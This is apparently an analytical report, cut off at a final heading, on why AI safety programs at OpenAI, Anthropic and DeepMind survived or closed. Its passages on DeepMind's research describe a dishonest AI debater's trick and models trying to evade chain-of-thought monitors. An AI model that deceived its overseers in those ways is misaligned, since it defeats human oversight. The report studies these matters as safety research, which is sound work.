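At OpenAI, the nonprofit's directors and the chief executive came into open conflict, and the outcome showed how much the legal structure could do. There is no such evidence for Anthropic, largely because the founders have influence over every part of the arrangement. They created the trust and gave it the company's purpose, and the company's board selected the first trustees. The chief executive gives an opinion on new trustees. The founders elect the directors the trust does not and, with the employees' help, can overrule the trust. In the filing seen by Reuters and reported in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), Anthropic justifies a voting rule with a claim about the founders' beliefs, calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

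As long as the founders want to pay for safety research, a program will survive whether or not the trust has any real power. The survival of interpretability and model welfare therefore fits both explanations, the founders' beliefs and the trust's governance, equally well. The timing slightly favours belief, because the founders paid for interpretability before the trust could elect any directors. If the founders ever lost interest and only their beliefs had protected the programs, cuts should follow within a budget cycle or two. If governance also protected them, the trust's directors should at least delay the cuts. Given what trustees can do about budgets, a delay seems the most to expect.

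The founders could also fall out with each other, as several of them did with their colleagues at OpenAI in 2020. A majority of the remaining founders must agree on how to vote the Class F share. If they can't, its votes generally split in the same proportions as those of Class A shareholders. If six founders remained and divided three to three, public investors could therefore elect three directors. Only the trust's four directors could then protect a costly research program from shareholders who wanted its chips for customers, so it would matter a great deal whether the trustees had filled every seat.

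## DeepMind's failed bid for independence and its lasting safety team

From 2014 to 2021 DeepMind's founders tried to set up a body outside Google's control that would have a say over advanced AI, roughly what Anthropic's founders later built for their own company. They never got one that worked, and Google's parent, Alphabet, still owns DeepMind outright. Yet DeepMind's technical safety team, which dates from about 2016, kept growing after the bid failed and was still hiring in the summer of 2026. A second program, DeepMind Ethics and Society, opened in 2017 and faded within a few years.

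### The ethics board

Demis Hassabis did not have to sell DeepMind. According to Hodson's 2019 investigation *DeepMind and Google*, which drew on 25 sources, the company had plenty of cash and planned to fund its research by designing games. But Google could offer far more money and computing power, and Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating terms that would give him both and let him keep control.

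The two companies signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which London barristers had drafted. Under it, an Ethics Board would control DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it was created. A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing. Another source said all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about it. Alex Turner, a safety researcher who resigned in 2026, writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that Google also promised never to use DeepMind's AI for military purposes.

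The board hardly functioned. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind research scientist, has written that it held one informal meeting in 2015 and that the company then effectively abandoned it. In 2019, Hodson still described the board as a real constraint on Google. Both accounts could be right, because a contract can stay in force even if the board it creates does not meet, and this board had little to do until somebody built AGI.

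Even a working board would have done little for safety researchers. As Hodson describes it, the agreement settled who would control a future technology but did not guarantee anyone a budget or chips in the meantime. OpenAI's Charter also lacked such a guarantee.

A smaller panel at DeepMind fared no better. In 2016 Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder, set up DeepMind Health, which was building an app to warn hospital doctors when a patient's condition worsened. Because the work required patient records, he appointed an Independent Review Panel of prominent outsiders. One member, Mike Bracken, quit in December 2017. People familiar with the event told Hodson that Bracken suspected the panel was for show and had asked for the powers of a non-executive director, and that Suleyman scoffed. DeepMind said it did not recall this, and the panel's head argued that members were unusually free to speak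 openly.

That freedom did not help when its parent company changed plans. In November 2018 Google announced its own health division, and within a week it emerged that DeepMind Health would become part of Google's health work. DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice.

### The end of the talks

The founders also negotiated for years over a new legal structure for the whole company. Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 book on Hassabis describes a plan for a board with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. Either company would have needed at least two of the independents to win a contested vote, so DeepMind could have overruled its owner with their support.

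*What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, lists other proposals, including a partial spin-out and a legal structure used by nonprofit groups. Alphabet called off the talks in late April 2021. It had paid more than $500 million for DeepMind and was still covering its losses, so these structures made no financial sense for it. The news article *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* also pointed to Google's obvious wish to make some money from DeepMind's researchers. Hassabis told employees on a video call that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

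Hassabis had employee support that OpenAI's directors lacked in 2023. Hodson found that many employees felt closer to him and his mission than to Google, so Google risked losing them to a rival if it pushed him too far. But Google had legal control, the money and the servers. OpenAI's directors had legal control, but Microsoft supplied the money and the servers, and the directors lost. In both cases the side that paid for the computers won, though two cases can't prove much.

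By Turner's account, Hassabis came to think that an oversight board would probably fail in a real crisis, and that mutual trust and a role in decisions would achieve more. OpenAI's crisis gives this view some support. Turner replies that a person with a role in decisions faces the same pressure as a board, with less transparency, and has shares, friendships and a self-image that depend on the company.

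### Money from the parent

Although Alphabet denied DeepMind independence, it funded the lab generously. In 2017 DeepMind billed other Alphabet companies £54 million and still lost £282 million, which implies that those fees covered about a sixth of its costs of roughly £336 million. Its best-known service to its parent was cutting the energy that Google's data centres used for cooling. One Google employee told Hodson that DeepMind publicised such work so it could claim to add some value.

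This slack was unusual because DeepMind had not earned the revenue that paid for its research. Unlike OpenAI in 2019, it did not have to court investors, and for most of its first decade it had few customers outside its parent company. Its safety researchers therefore had no product team within DeepMind to compete with.

Alphabet's wealth alone did not guarantee DeepMind's funding. Alphabet put Google Fiber, its internet service, on hold once it became clear that a return would take decades, and AI researchers wondered privately whether its finance chief would treat DeepMind the same way. Hodson gives two reasons why that hadn't happened. DeepMind kept producing triumphs that reflected well on Google, such as AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go. Larry Page, then Alphabet's chief executive, was also sympathetic, and had said early in his career that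 he built Google solely to found an AI company. So Page's beliefs mattered as well as those of Hassabis.

### The technical safety team

In 2017 two DeepMind researchers, Jan Leike and the company's third co-founder, Shane Legg, helped write the joint DeepMind and OpenAI paper on the simulated backflip. Leike later moved to OpenAI, where he led Superalignment, and DeepMind's program continued without him. *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams*, a recruitment notice from before the 2023 merger with Google Brain, describes two teams in a group called Technical AGI Safety. The Alignment Team studied how to prevent an AI system from knowingly acting against its designers' wishes. The Scalable Alignment Team worked on making capable systems do what people want, even when people find it hard to know what they want.

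These two teams evolved into today's AGI Safety and Alignment Team, according to *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring* (2025). In 2025, Anca Dragan, Rohin Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr led the team, and Legg was its executive sponsor. By July 2026, Shah was leading it, according to *The AGI Safety and Alignment Team at Google DeepMind is hiring*.

The team grew by 39 percent in 2023 and by another 37 percent in the first part of 2024, according to *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, its August 2024 summary of its work. It had therefore nearly doubled in about twenty months. A team member put its size at 30 to 50 people, depending on who is counted. Also in August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that about 14 of OpenAI's roughly 30 researchers on the long-term safety of AGI had left.

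The two counts use different criteria, but one group was clearly growing while the other shrank. Both companies were racing to build chatbots at the time, and Google had merged its two AI groups to catch up, so commercial pressure alone can't explain OpenAI's staff losses.

The growth also came after the talks with Alphabet failed. No charter, nonprofit or trust governed the team, and Google executives dominated the ethics board that reviewed DeepMind's work. A safety program can therefore last a decade without mission governance, at least when a wealthy parent company pays for it and a founder stays to support it.

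In 2024 the team worked mainly on interpretability, "amplified oversight" (helping people judge AI systems that know more than they do), and the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's counterpart to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The team was pleased that such a small group had led the strategy for a company as large as Google.

The framework gave the team influence but no veto. The team agreed with critics that the first version contained no commitments. It argued that the science was young and that what mattered was whether people did the work, citing the dangerous-capability tests it had run on Gemini 1.5. Later versions were more specific. Shah and Farquhar (2026) write in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the second version made Google the first company to include a section on misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. The third added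 harmful manipulation, which is closely related to the persuasion risk that OpenAI dropped from its framework in 2025.

### From research to production

In 2024 the interpretability researchers concentrated on sparse autoencoders, the technique Anthropic was using to list the concepts inside Claude. They improved the method and released Gemma Scope, a large set of trained autoencoders, so academics could study Google's open models. They also tried autoencoders on practical safety tasks, with mostly negative results. In 2025 the team moved most of its effort to other methods, though Gemma Scope 2, a later release for outside researchers, still includes autoencoders.

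That year the team also formed a new group to make models safer in production by using their internal workings, according to *The GDM AGI Safety Alignment Team is hiring for Applied Interpretability*. One result is the probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. For example, researchers could record that activity while a model handles a thousand requests for help with a cyberattack and a thousand harmless ones, train the classifier to tell the two apart, and then run it whenever the model is in use. This takes little extra computation because the model already produces the activity. The team helped to build probes into Google's defences against misuse of Gemini. This required changes to many parts of Google's systems, and Shah and Farquhar credit the Frontier Safety Framework with making the company start early enough.

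Alignment researchers made a similar turn. In the discussion under the 2024 summary, a team member argued against making practical work on current models the team's main job. They guessed that focusing on it alone would slow research progress about tenfold, "at least while models are still not that capable". Two years later, a line of research called Deep Alignment works closely with the Gemini teams to get its methods into production.

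Shah and Farquhar say the team used to avoid Gemini's current priorities because they took a lot of effort and seemed a poor analogy for future risks. They now think today's models resemble the systems that may soon speed up AI research, so methods that work on today's models should often work on those systems too. The change also suits their employer, which wants a better Gemini. But the 2024 comment had already described the circumstance in which the team would change course, so it is less likely that the researchers invented their reason afterwards.

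As with Anthropic's interpretability program, this makes the team's survival weaker evidence of what its company would pay for safety alone. Some of the team's research is still far from any product. The amplified-oversight group works mostly on debates between AI systems and has not yet published most of its recent experiments.

The team has published a theoretical result that a chatbot company has no immediate use for. It addresses a trick that a dishonest debater could use. The debater breaks an easy problem into many hard pieces, one of which contains an error, and the opponent can't tell which. In the team's version of debate, the opponent estimates how likely each claim is to be true instead of having to find the flawed one. The dishonest debater must then say which estimate is unreasonable, but it can't, because it doesn't know where the error is either.

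The team attaches most importance to its work on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Many researchers considered this text nearly useless for catching bad behaviour, because models sometimes write reasons that did not produce their answers. DeepMind's researchers argued that this tends to happen on easy tasks, which a model could solve without the text. They argued that when a model needs to write out its steps to solve a hard problem, the important steps have to appear in the text, where a monitor can find them. Their experiments supported this, as models struggled to evade monitors in such cases. Shah and Farquhar believe the work helped bring about a tentative industry consensus on preserving readable reasoning.

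### What became of Ethics and Society

DeepMind Ethics and Society opened in October 2017 to study the ethical and social questions that AI raises, with the philosopher Nick Bostrom as an adviser. It counts as a non-product safety program under a broad definition of safety, because no product release depended on its findings.

The end of Ethics and Society is poorly documented, and DeepMind seems never to have announced it. When the AGI safety researchers described the wider safety organisation in August 2024, they listed their own team, a group that trained Gemini models to be safe, and Voices of All in Alignment, which worked on representing different values and viewpoints. That last group dealt with a question that Ethics and Society might have asked, but no public record connects the two. Most likely, DeepMind absorbed the unit, its mandate lapsed, and its remaining researchers continued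 elsewhere. The unit's ethicists may also have worked in a part of the company that the list did not cover.

Both programs had the same chief executive, owner and source of money, so the explanation for their different fates must be particular to each. One possibility is that each program's fate depended on its sponsor. Suleyman, the co-founder who had set up the health panel, announced in December 2019 that he was leaving for a policy job at Google, while Legg stayed. The power explanation predicts this pattern, although Suleyman is easier to identify as the unit's natural sponsor now than he would have been in 2017.

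Overlap with Google's own work may have mattered as much. Google already had staff studying the ethics of AI and planned to add more in 2021, according to Singh. It took over DeepMind Health just as it was setting up a health division. Google had much less work that overlapped with the AGI safety team's, so it had less reason to merge that team with another.

Events in 2026 fit this pattern. In August, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google was about to move a team of roughly 90 people from DeepMind to the organisation that handles its lobbying and public policy. Despite the headline, this team appears to be separate from Shah's and larger. It assesses the risks of Gemini, including chemical, biological and nuclear ones, according to the Russian news report *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth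 Sahara, 2026). Some staff feared that the team would lose independence and become worse at spotting dangers in new models. They also worried about access, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*.

Google moved its risk assessors closer to its lobbyists, a month after OpenAI had moved its safety teams under its research leaders. Google's change will probably affect the AGI safety team, because Frontier Safety work now depends on many partner teams across the company.

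### What Hassabis and Legg believed

Its leaders' beliefs help explain why DeepMind had an AGI safety team at all. In a 2011 interview on the forum LessWrong, Legg ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, ahead of engineered pathogens. DeepMind was then a few months old and had no product to sell. In 2023 he and Hassabis both signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

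Hassabis has usually sounded more hopeful. In a summer 2026 essay he called AGI potentially one of the most beneficial technologies ever invented, but warned that the field was not giving itself enough time to get the next step right. He proposed an American standards body that would test the most advanced models and could coordinate a slowdown among the companies if necessary. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, welcomed the warning but complained that the proposal had no plan for what to do once tests showed a model was dangerous.

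Hassabis and Legg's actions are better evidence of their beliefs than their statements. Hassabis spent years negotiating with his employer for an independent structure, which suggests that he meant what he said about the dangers of leaving AGI to one company. When Alphabet refused, he stayed and worked within its terms. Legg used his reputation and seniority to support a small research team, and he was still its sponsor in 2025.

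Shah, who runs the team, is less alarmed than many people in his field. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in December 2025, he said catastrophic misalignment was plausible but unlikely, and that the harder problem was putting safety work into practice under an AI company's competing constraints. Someone with that outlook probably finds it easier to last at Google than someone who expects disaster. Yann LeCun, the AI scientist who blamed Superalignment's end on its members' extremism, would presumably agree. But a team that fits in well may be slower to object when it should.

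### The Pentagon contract

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the US Defense Department use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). In 2018 Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman and DeepMind itself had signed a pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Google's AI principles of the same year ruled out building weapons, but Google removed that commitment in February 2025, in an announcement Hassabis co-wrote. Turner reports that Hassabis later told staff the principles had not changed.

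Turner, who had been on the safety team for more than two years, spent two months trying to stop the deal from inside. He gathered about 250 signatures on a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and wrote a 25-page counterproposal in his own time. Under it, a seven-seat review body, with two seats for the cloud division, would advise on sensitive contracts. The body could delay a deal by at most ten days. Managers could overrule it, but they would have to disclose this to all AI employees in a yearly report.

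Dean did not take up the idea. On April 1 Turner sent the proposal directly to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They never gave him an assessment, and Google signed the deal before the end of the month. More than 580 employees signed a letter against it. In a post on X quoted by Fortune (2026), Turner wrote that Google had affirmed it could not veto how the government used its models and had agreed to modify the models' safety filters. He resigned in June, and when he published his essay he knew of only one other person who had left over the contract.

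For Turner, the episode settled the argument about trust. Hassabis's position inside Google had not won a single binding restriction on what Turner considered the clearest ethical question the company would face, so he saw no reason to expect more from it later. He concedes that Hassabis's presence may have averted something worse, and that Google's internal checks sometimes work, since it stopped bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review. But the reviewers could judge that project because they knew its purpose, and a contract allowing any lawful use doesn't specify one.

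The contract also limits what the safety team can do. The team relies heavily on monitoring models' written reasoning, and people have to run the monitors and investigate what they flag. Google's staff can't do this work on classified networks, which are cut off from Google's own systems, and Turner doubts that the military will have trained people in place by default. He is guessing at how Google has installed Gemini there, and the Pentagon could build that expertise. If he is right, the researchers could keep their mandate, staff and chips and still have no influence over one of the riskiest places where Google's models run.

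In May a group of DeepMind employees in London began what Nolan describes as the first formal attempt to unionise at a frontier AI lab. One researcher told Fortune (2026) that they wanted a place in ethics reviews, in decisions about deployment "or even on the Alphabet board". DeepMind's founders had wanted much the same influence. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Britain's conciliation service.

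### Hassabis steps aside

On August 5, 2026, Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that he would also be Alphabet's chief scientist and keep running its drug-discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over without the chief executive title, as a senior vice president reporting to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Dean left the same day to start a company. Turner has since praised him for honouring his weapons pledge, while acknowledging that no public information links his exit to the Pentagon deal.

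Kavukcuoglu works at Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that power was moving there from London and that the lab was losing some of its independence. Engineers quoted in Fortune's *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (2026) feared that the firewall between DeepMind and its parent was breaking down. Google disputes this, saying that London remains central, Hassabis will stay there, and DeepMind keeps its research autonomy.

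The change may have been smaller than it looked. The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages* cites a Semafor report that Hassabis had handed daily operations to Kavukcuoglu about a year earlier, had found management unfulfilling and was not forced out. One of Nolan's engineers also described reporting lines moving away from him gradually. If so, the safety team had already spent about a year without his day-to-day protection, during which it expanded its work with Gemini and opened new positions. It recruits in San Francisco as well as London, so a shift towards California would not isolate it.

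The August announcements did not change the position of Legg, the team's sponsor, and Hassabis was never its named sponsor. The power explanation therefore predicts no sudden cut. The greater risk probably comes from the pressure on Kavukcuoglu to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release dates by August, and he told staff that his primary focus was the clearest possible path to delivering the Gemini roadmap. One engineer told Nolan that when something at Google underperforms, the usual response is a huge reorganisation and "a reallocation of compute and priorities".

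Many DeepMind researchers were frustrated by their limited access to Google's own AI chips, which its cloud business sells to rivals such as Anthropic, according to a CNBC report cited by The Decoder. For years Google's wealth spared DeepMind's safety researchers from competing with customers for chips, but now both draw on the same supply. Google has a product reason to give chips to work on probes and monitors, because Gemini uses them. The theoretical work on debate has no such use, and would probably be cut first if Legg left or chips became scarcer.

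## Company revenue set against the fate of the programs

DeepMind's safety researchers never depended on their own lab's revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic sell their models, and between 2020 and 2026 each company's annual sales grew from almost nothing to tens of billions of dollars. Over the same years OpenAI closed several safety teams, while Anthropic isn't known to have closed any. Revenue could explain these outcomes in three ways. Research that helps sell products may survive (payoff), a richer company may be able to afford research that earns nothing (slack), or a growing business may take chips and people away from such research (crowding-out).

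### Revenue from 2020 to 2026

Press reports mix audited revenue, which is a full year's sales checked by an outside accountant, with annualised revenue or "run rate", which is usually one month's sales multiplied by twelve. The two differ widely when a company is growing fast. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* gives Anthropic's run rate as $1 billion in December 2024 and $9 billion at the end of 2025. *Anthropic IPO filing pairs explosive growth with an $80B loss* (Almazora, 2026) gives the company's revenue for the whole of 2025 as $4.59 billion. Quartz (2026) reported revenue of $10 billion for 2025, probably because the reporter mistook a run rate for a year's sales.

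Anthropic's yearly figures come from its prospectus, which must include audited annual accounts. Its 2026 figures are unaudited, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI has filed its listing papers confidentially, so its figures come from press reports. Its yearly figures are from TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026), and those for its latest quarter are from *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). The remaining run rates are from Quartz, The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* and PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026).

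| Year | OpenAI revenue (reported) | Anthropic revenue (prospectus) | Run rates (annualised) | Safety programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Not published; first paid product | Not yet founded | | OpenAI's interpretability work loses its leader |
| 2021 | Not published | Nothing on sale | | Anthropic starts interpretability |
| 2022 | Not published | Nothing on sale | | OpenAI's human feedback work has grown |
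| 2023 | Not published | $41 million | | OpenAI starts Superalignment and Preparedness |
| 2024 | $3.7 billion | $386 million | Anthropic: $87 million (January), $1 billion (December) | OpenAI closes Superalignment and AGI Readiness, starts Mission Alignment |
| 2025 | $13.07 billion | $4.59 billion | Anthropic: $4 billion (July), $9 billion (December). OpenAI: about $20 billion (December) | Anthropic starts model welfare |
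| 2026 | $10 billion (third quarter) | $33.2 billion (nine months) | Anthropic: $47 billion (May). OpenAI: above $40 billion (August) | OpenAI closes Mission Alignment and splits up Preparedness, which it denies closing |

DeepMind is missing from the table because Alphabet paid most of its costs for years, and since 2023 DeepMind has been the main AI lab of a company that earns most of its money from other businesses. The lab's technical safety team lasted throughout, but DeepMind Ethics and Society did not.

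OpenAI and Anthropic also relied largely on investors' money. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*), so its revenue covered about 38 percent of its costs. Anthropic had an operating loss of $8.06 billion that year, so its revenue covered about 36 percent. In April 2025, Anthropic announced its model welfare program, and OpenAI published a safety framework that no longer mentioned the Preparedness team. OpenAI earned almost three times as much as Anthropic, but revenue covered a similar share of costs at both companies, so neither dependence on investors nor a lack of revenue explains why their programs fared differently.

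### Payoff: did useful research outlast the rest?

OpenAI's record fits the idea that safety programs last when they are commercially useful. Human feedback research had a use in products by 2022, and it grew. The company needed the preparedness tests to release models, and the tests continued after the preparedness team was reorganized. No program with an established use in products ended outright at any of the three companies.

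Eight programs had no such use when their fate was decided. Five ended or lost their separate team: OpenAI's first interpretability group, Superalignment, AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and DeepMind's Ethics and Society. The other three lasted: DeepMind's AGI safety team and Anthropic's interpretability and model welfare research. A use in products therefore seems to protect a program, but some programs survive without one. Two of the three survivors have since gained uses, in monitoring Claude and defending Gemini against misuse, so the payoff version will fit them better from now on.

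Published papers give a broader view than a handful of teams. This table groups the 80 safety papers that Delaney and colleagues counted at the three companies by topic, and gives their judgement of the commercial reasons to work on each.

| Topic | Papers, January 2022 to July 2024 | Commercial incentive, as Delaney and colleagues judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Better human feedback | 31 | Strong for methods ready to use, since they make chatbots more helpful |
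| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | Indirect: helps hiring, may help with rules on explaining decisions |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 | Strong: opens up high-stakes uses |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Strong: regulators increasingly want them |
| Power-seeking | 3 | Weak: may make models less valuable |
| Honest AI | 3 | Fairly strong: customers want fewer false answers |
| Safety by design | 2 | Weak: speculative and far from products |
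| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | Some: helps with privacy law |
| Model organisms | 1 | Weak or negative: may alarm the public and create legal liability |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Mixed: useful for AI agents, but blame for failures is unclear |

Human feedback, robustness and evaluations, which all have clear business uses, account for 50 of the 80 papers. Power-seeking, safety by design, model organisms and multi-agent safety account for only six. This is roughly what we would expect if companies favored research with a commercial payoff. Interpretability is the big exception, and most of its papers came from Anthropic. Honest AI is a smaller exception in the other direction. Delaney and colleagues thought it would make models much more useful but found only three papers on it.

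The count has weaknesses that Delaney and colleagues partly acknowledge. It leaves out unpublished work, and companies have good reason to keep robustness research secret because it could help attackers. Arthur Conmy, who knows the interpretability literature well, commented under a post by Stein-Perlman (2024), *IAPS*, that the data missed about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability papers from the period. If so, Anthropic was less exceptional than it looked, and DeepMind was also publishing a good deal of research with only indirect business value.

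The count also stops in July 2024, before most of the closures and reorganisations. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to gain little more reason to study model organisms, multi-agent safety or safety by design, and the evidence since then is mixed. In 2025 some Anthropic researchers did a kind of model-organism research by planting a flaw in a model for others to find, and in 2026 Anthropic published Cassel and colleagues' study of how models treat other AI systems. Companies were supposed to have only weak or mixed incentives to study model organisms or multi-agent safety. Delaney and colleagues also found no papers on controlling AI systems that might be untrustworthy, but they did not list this among the topics likely to stay neglected. By 2026 OpenAI was devoting substantial compute to monitoring its most capable models, which fits the payoff explanation, since a company that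 wants to use such models has to keep them under control.

A proper test would repeat the 2024 count with the same topics. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* has a larger count, covering 9,439 generative AI papers that five companies and six universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. It is less suitable here because it counts technical and applied work on reliability as governance research, and companies need much of that work for their products anyway. The two counts are also not fully independent, because the larger one uses Delaney and colleagues' list of papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites.

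### Slack: did more money bring more safety work?

Revenue growth at OpenAI mostly did not bring a larger safety staff. Jacob Hilton counted about 30 safety researchers there in August 2022, and Daniel Kokotajlo gave about the same number for the period before the 2024 departures. They may have counted differently, but there is no sign that the group grew with sales, which were far higher in 2024 than in 2022. More money did bring a bigger promise, 20 percent of compute for the Superalignment team, but the team never received it.

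DeepMind's AGI safety team nearly doubled over 2023 and early 2024, which fits the idea that spare money, in this case from a parent company, helps safety programs last. But DeepMind's Ethics and Society unit faded despite having the same rich parent.

Later staffing figures each cover a single group, such as the roughly 90 people on Google's Gemini risk team in August 2026. These groups do different work, so comparing their sizes doesn't reveal which company employs more safety researchers.

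Anthropic best supports the idea that financial slack keeps programs alive, but only in its later years. A hypothetical research program costing a steady $40 million a year would have taken nearly all of the company's revenue in 2023, about a tenth in 2024 and less than one percent in 2025. At the pace of the third quarter of 2026, it would take about 0.06 percent. Slack can explain why Anthropic doesn't need to cut a small program now. But the company began interpretability research with investors' money when it had no revenue, and it kept the program in 2024 despite an operating loss of $2.98 billion on $386 million of revenue.

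Anthropic has also spent its new wealth on things that earn nothing directly. In the third quarter of 2026 it recorded a $2.0 billion charge for its donation matching program, according to Rijo's report on the amended filing. The charge was non-cash, so it diverted no chips, and the program may help Anthropic recruit staff. Even so, that one quarter's charge is 50 times the invented research budget. A company that can absorb it could afford much more safety research if it had enough chips and suitable researchers.

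### Crowding-out: launches, chips and listings

Several cuts at OpenAI happened around the time of commercial events. Jan Leike resigned from Superalignment the week OpenAI released GPT-4o. The company closed AGI Readiness in October 2024, around the time it raised $6.6 billion, and split up Preparedness in the summer of 2026 as it got ready to list its shares.

This timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI releases products and raises money so often that almost any closure would fall near a release or a funding round. Superalignment is the only case in which insiders described how a program was crowded out. They said managers refused its requests for chips. AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment were small groups that studied policy or explained the company's mission, and nothing suggests that they used many chips, so closing them would have freed a few people at most.

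The effect of the listing is easier to test, because Anthropic was preparing one at the same time. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus, and its shares began trading in November. OpenAI's "streamlining" of Preparedness came between those dates. Anthropic is not known to have closed any safety program in those months, although it narrowed the goals of its interpretability research over the year and described the change two weeks after listing. Preparing to list was therefore not enough to make a company break up its safety teams. It could still have mattered at OpenAI, which had larger losses to explain to investors. OpenAI's adjusted losses widened in the third quarter, according to Dina.

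Chip shortages should hurt safety research most directly, and Anthropic clearly had one in 2026. It went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. The company attributed the change mainly to the donation charge and to $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, at much higher prices than similar compute under long contracts. When a company pays a premium for extra chips, it gives up more sales or training speed for every chip it assigns to an experiment.

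As far as outsiders know, Anthropic has not cut a safety program in response, but they might not be able to tell. A team can keep all its members while its share of compute falls, and Anthropic does not publish that share.

Google has a similar conflict. Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud business rose to about $121.3 billion in November 2026, and Google has promised to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic. Google is therefore earning money from a competitor on some of the chips that DeepMind's researchers complain they can't get. The AGI safety team was still hiring that summer. This also doesn't fit the simple explanation that products take resources from research, although hiring people and giving them enough chips are separate decisions.

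### What the compute bills could force

The best argument that revenue matters to the fate of safety programs is about the future. Until now, leaders who cared about safety could usually find the money for a small program, so they never had to choose between their beliefs and the company's survival. Anthropic's commitments could change that. It has agreed to pay about $895.4 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure, which is about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. *We must pay Google the difference* (Dina, 2026) reports that the total in the draft prospectus leaked in September was $518 billion, although the two totals may not cover the same contracts.

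Almazora notes that Anthropic can't cancel many of these contracts, or must pay for the capacity even if it doesn't use it. If sales fell, it would still owe the money and would have to cut other spending, such as salaries. That could happen because most customers pay by use and can cut back at any time. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, calling the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". Anthropic is more exposed than its rivals because it depends so heavily on business customers.

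Anthropic's reported losses are a poor guide to this danger. It lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, mostly because it had issued notes that investors could convert into shares. As the shares gained value, so did the notes, and accounting rules treat that as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. Mowshowitz points out that cash flow in those six months was positive, at $3.9 billion. With $131 billion on hand before the listing and about $117 billion expected from it, the company could pay more than a quarter of its commitments without selling anything. It is unlikely to have to cut a small research team to pay for chips soon.

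The fixed contracts might even help safety researchers in a slump. If customers left, Anthropic would have chips it had already paid for and could not sell, and researchers could use them at little extra cost. A safety program would then be more likely to lose staff than compute. In a boom, the company can easily pay researchers but has to take their chips from customers or from the next model. So neither rising nor falling revenue is clearly good for the program.

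OpenAI has less room for error because it spent about $2.60 for every dollar it earned in 2025. It has to keep persuading investors to provide more money, which gives them influence without any change to the company's charter, as Microsoft's veto showed in 2019.

### Safety as something customers buy

Anthropic may earn money from its safety programs indirectly, if they lead businesses to trust it more. More than 11,900 customers had spent at least $100,000 with it in a year, and about 250 had spent more than $10 million. Axios reports that Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers in April 2026, according to data from Ramp, a provider of company payment cards. The headline of Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* credits the company's focus on safety with helping it. On this view, interpretability benefited Anthropic from the beginning by improving its reputation.

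This is plausible for safety in general, but less so for the programs discussed here. A bank that buys Claude wants a model that won't leak its data or delete its files, and a company can provide that without studying model welfare. Delaney and colleagues thought progress in interpretability would impress technical recruits more than customers. So reputation probably helps Anthropic more in hiring than in sales, and hiring matters a lot because a few hundred people can build a frontier model and all of them have other offers.

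Anthropic's sales in 2026 are also tied more closely to the quality of its models than to its reputation for caution. Revenue growth fell from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to users disliking several Claude models and being impressed by OpenAI's Astra, which OpenAI had just rated critical for cyberattacks. Anthropic's safety programs changed little in those months.

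OpenAI's behaviour is a further reason to doubt that business customers pay for visible safety teams. By August 2026 its revenue from businesses had overtaken its revenue from ChatGPT, according to The Next Web. If those customers paid for visible safety teams, OpenAI had more reason than ever to keep a separate Preparedness team, yet it split up the team's work. But it publicly denied having disbanded the team, so it evidently saw some value in being seen to have one.

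### Why the trend proves little

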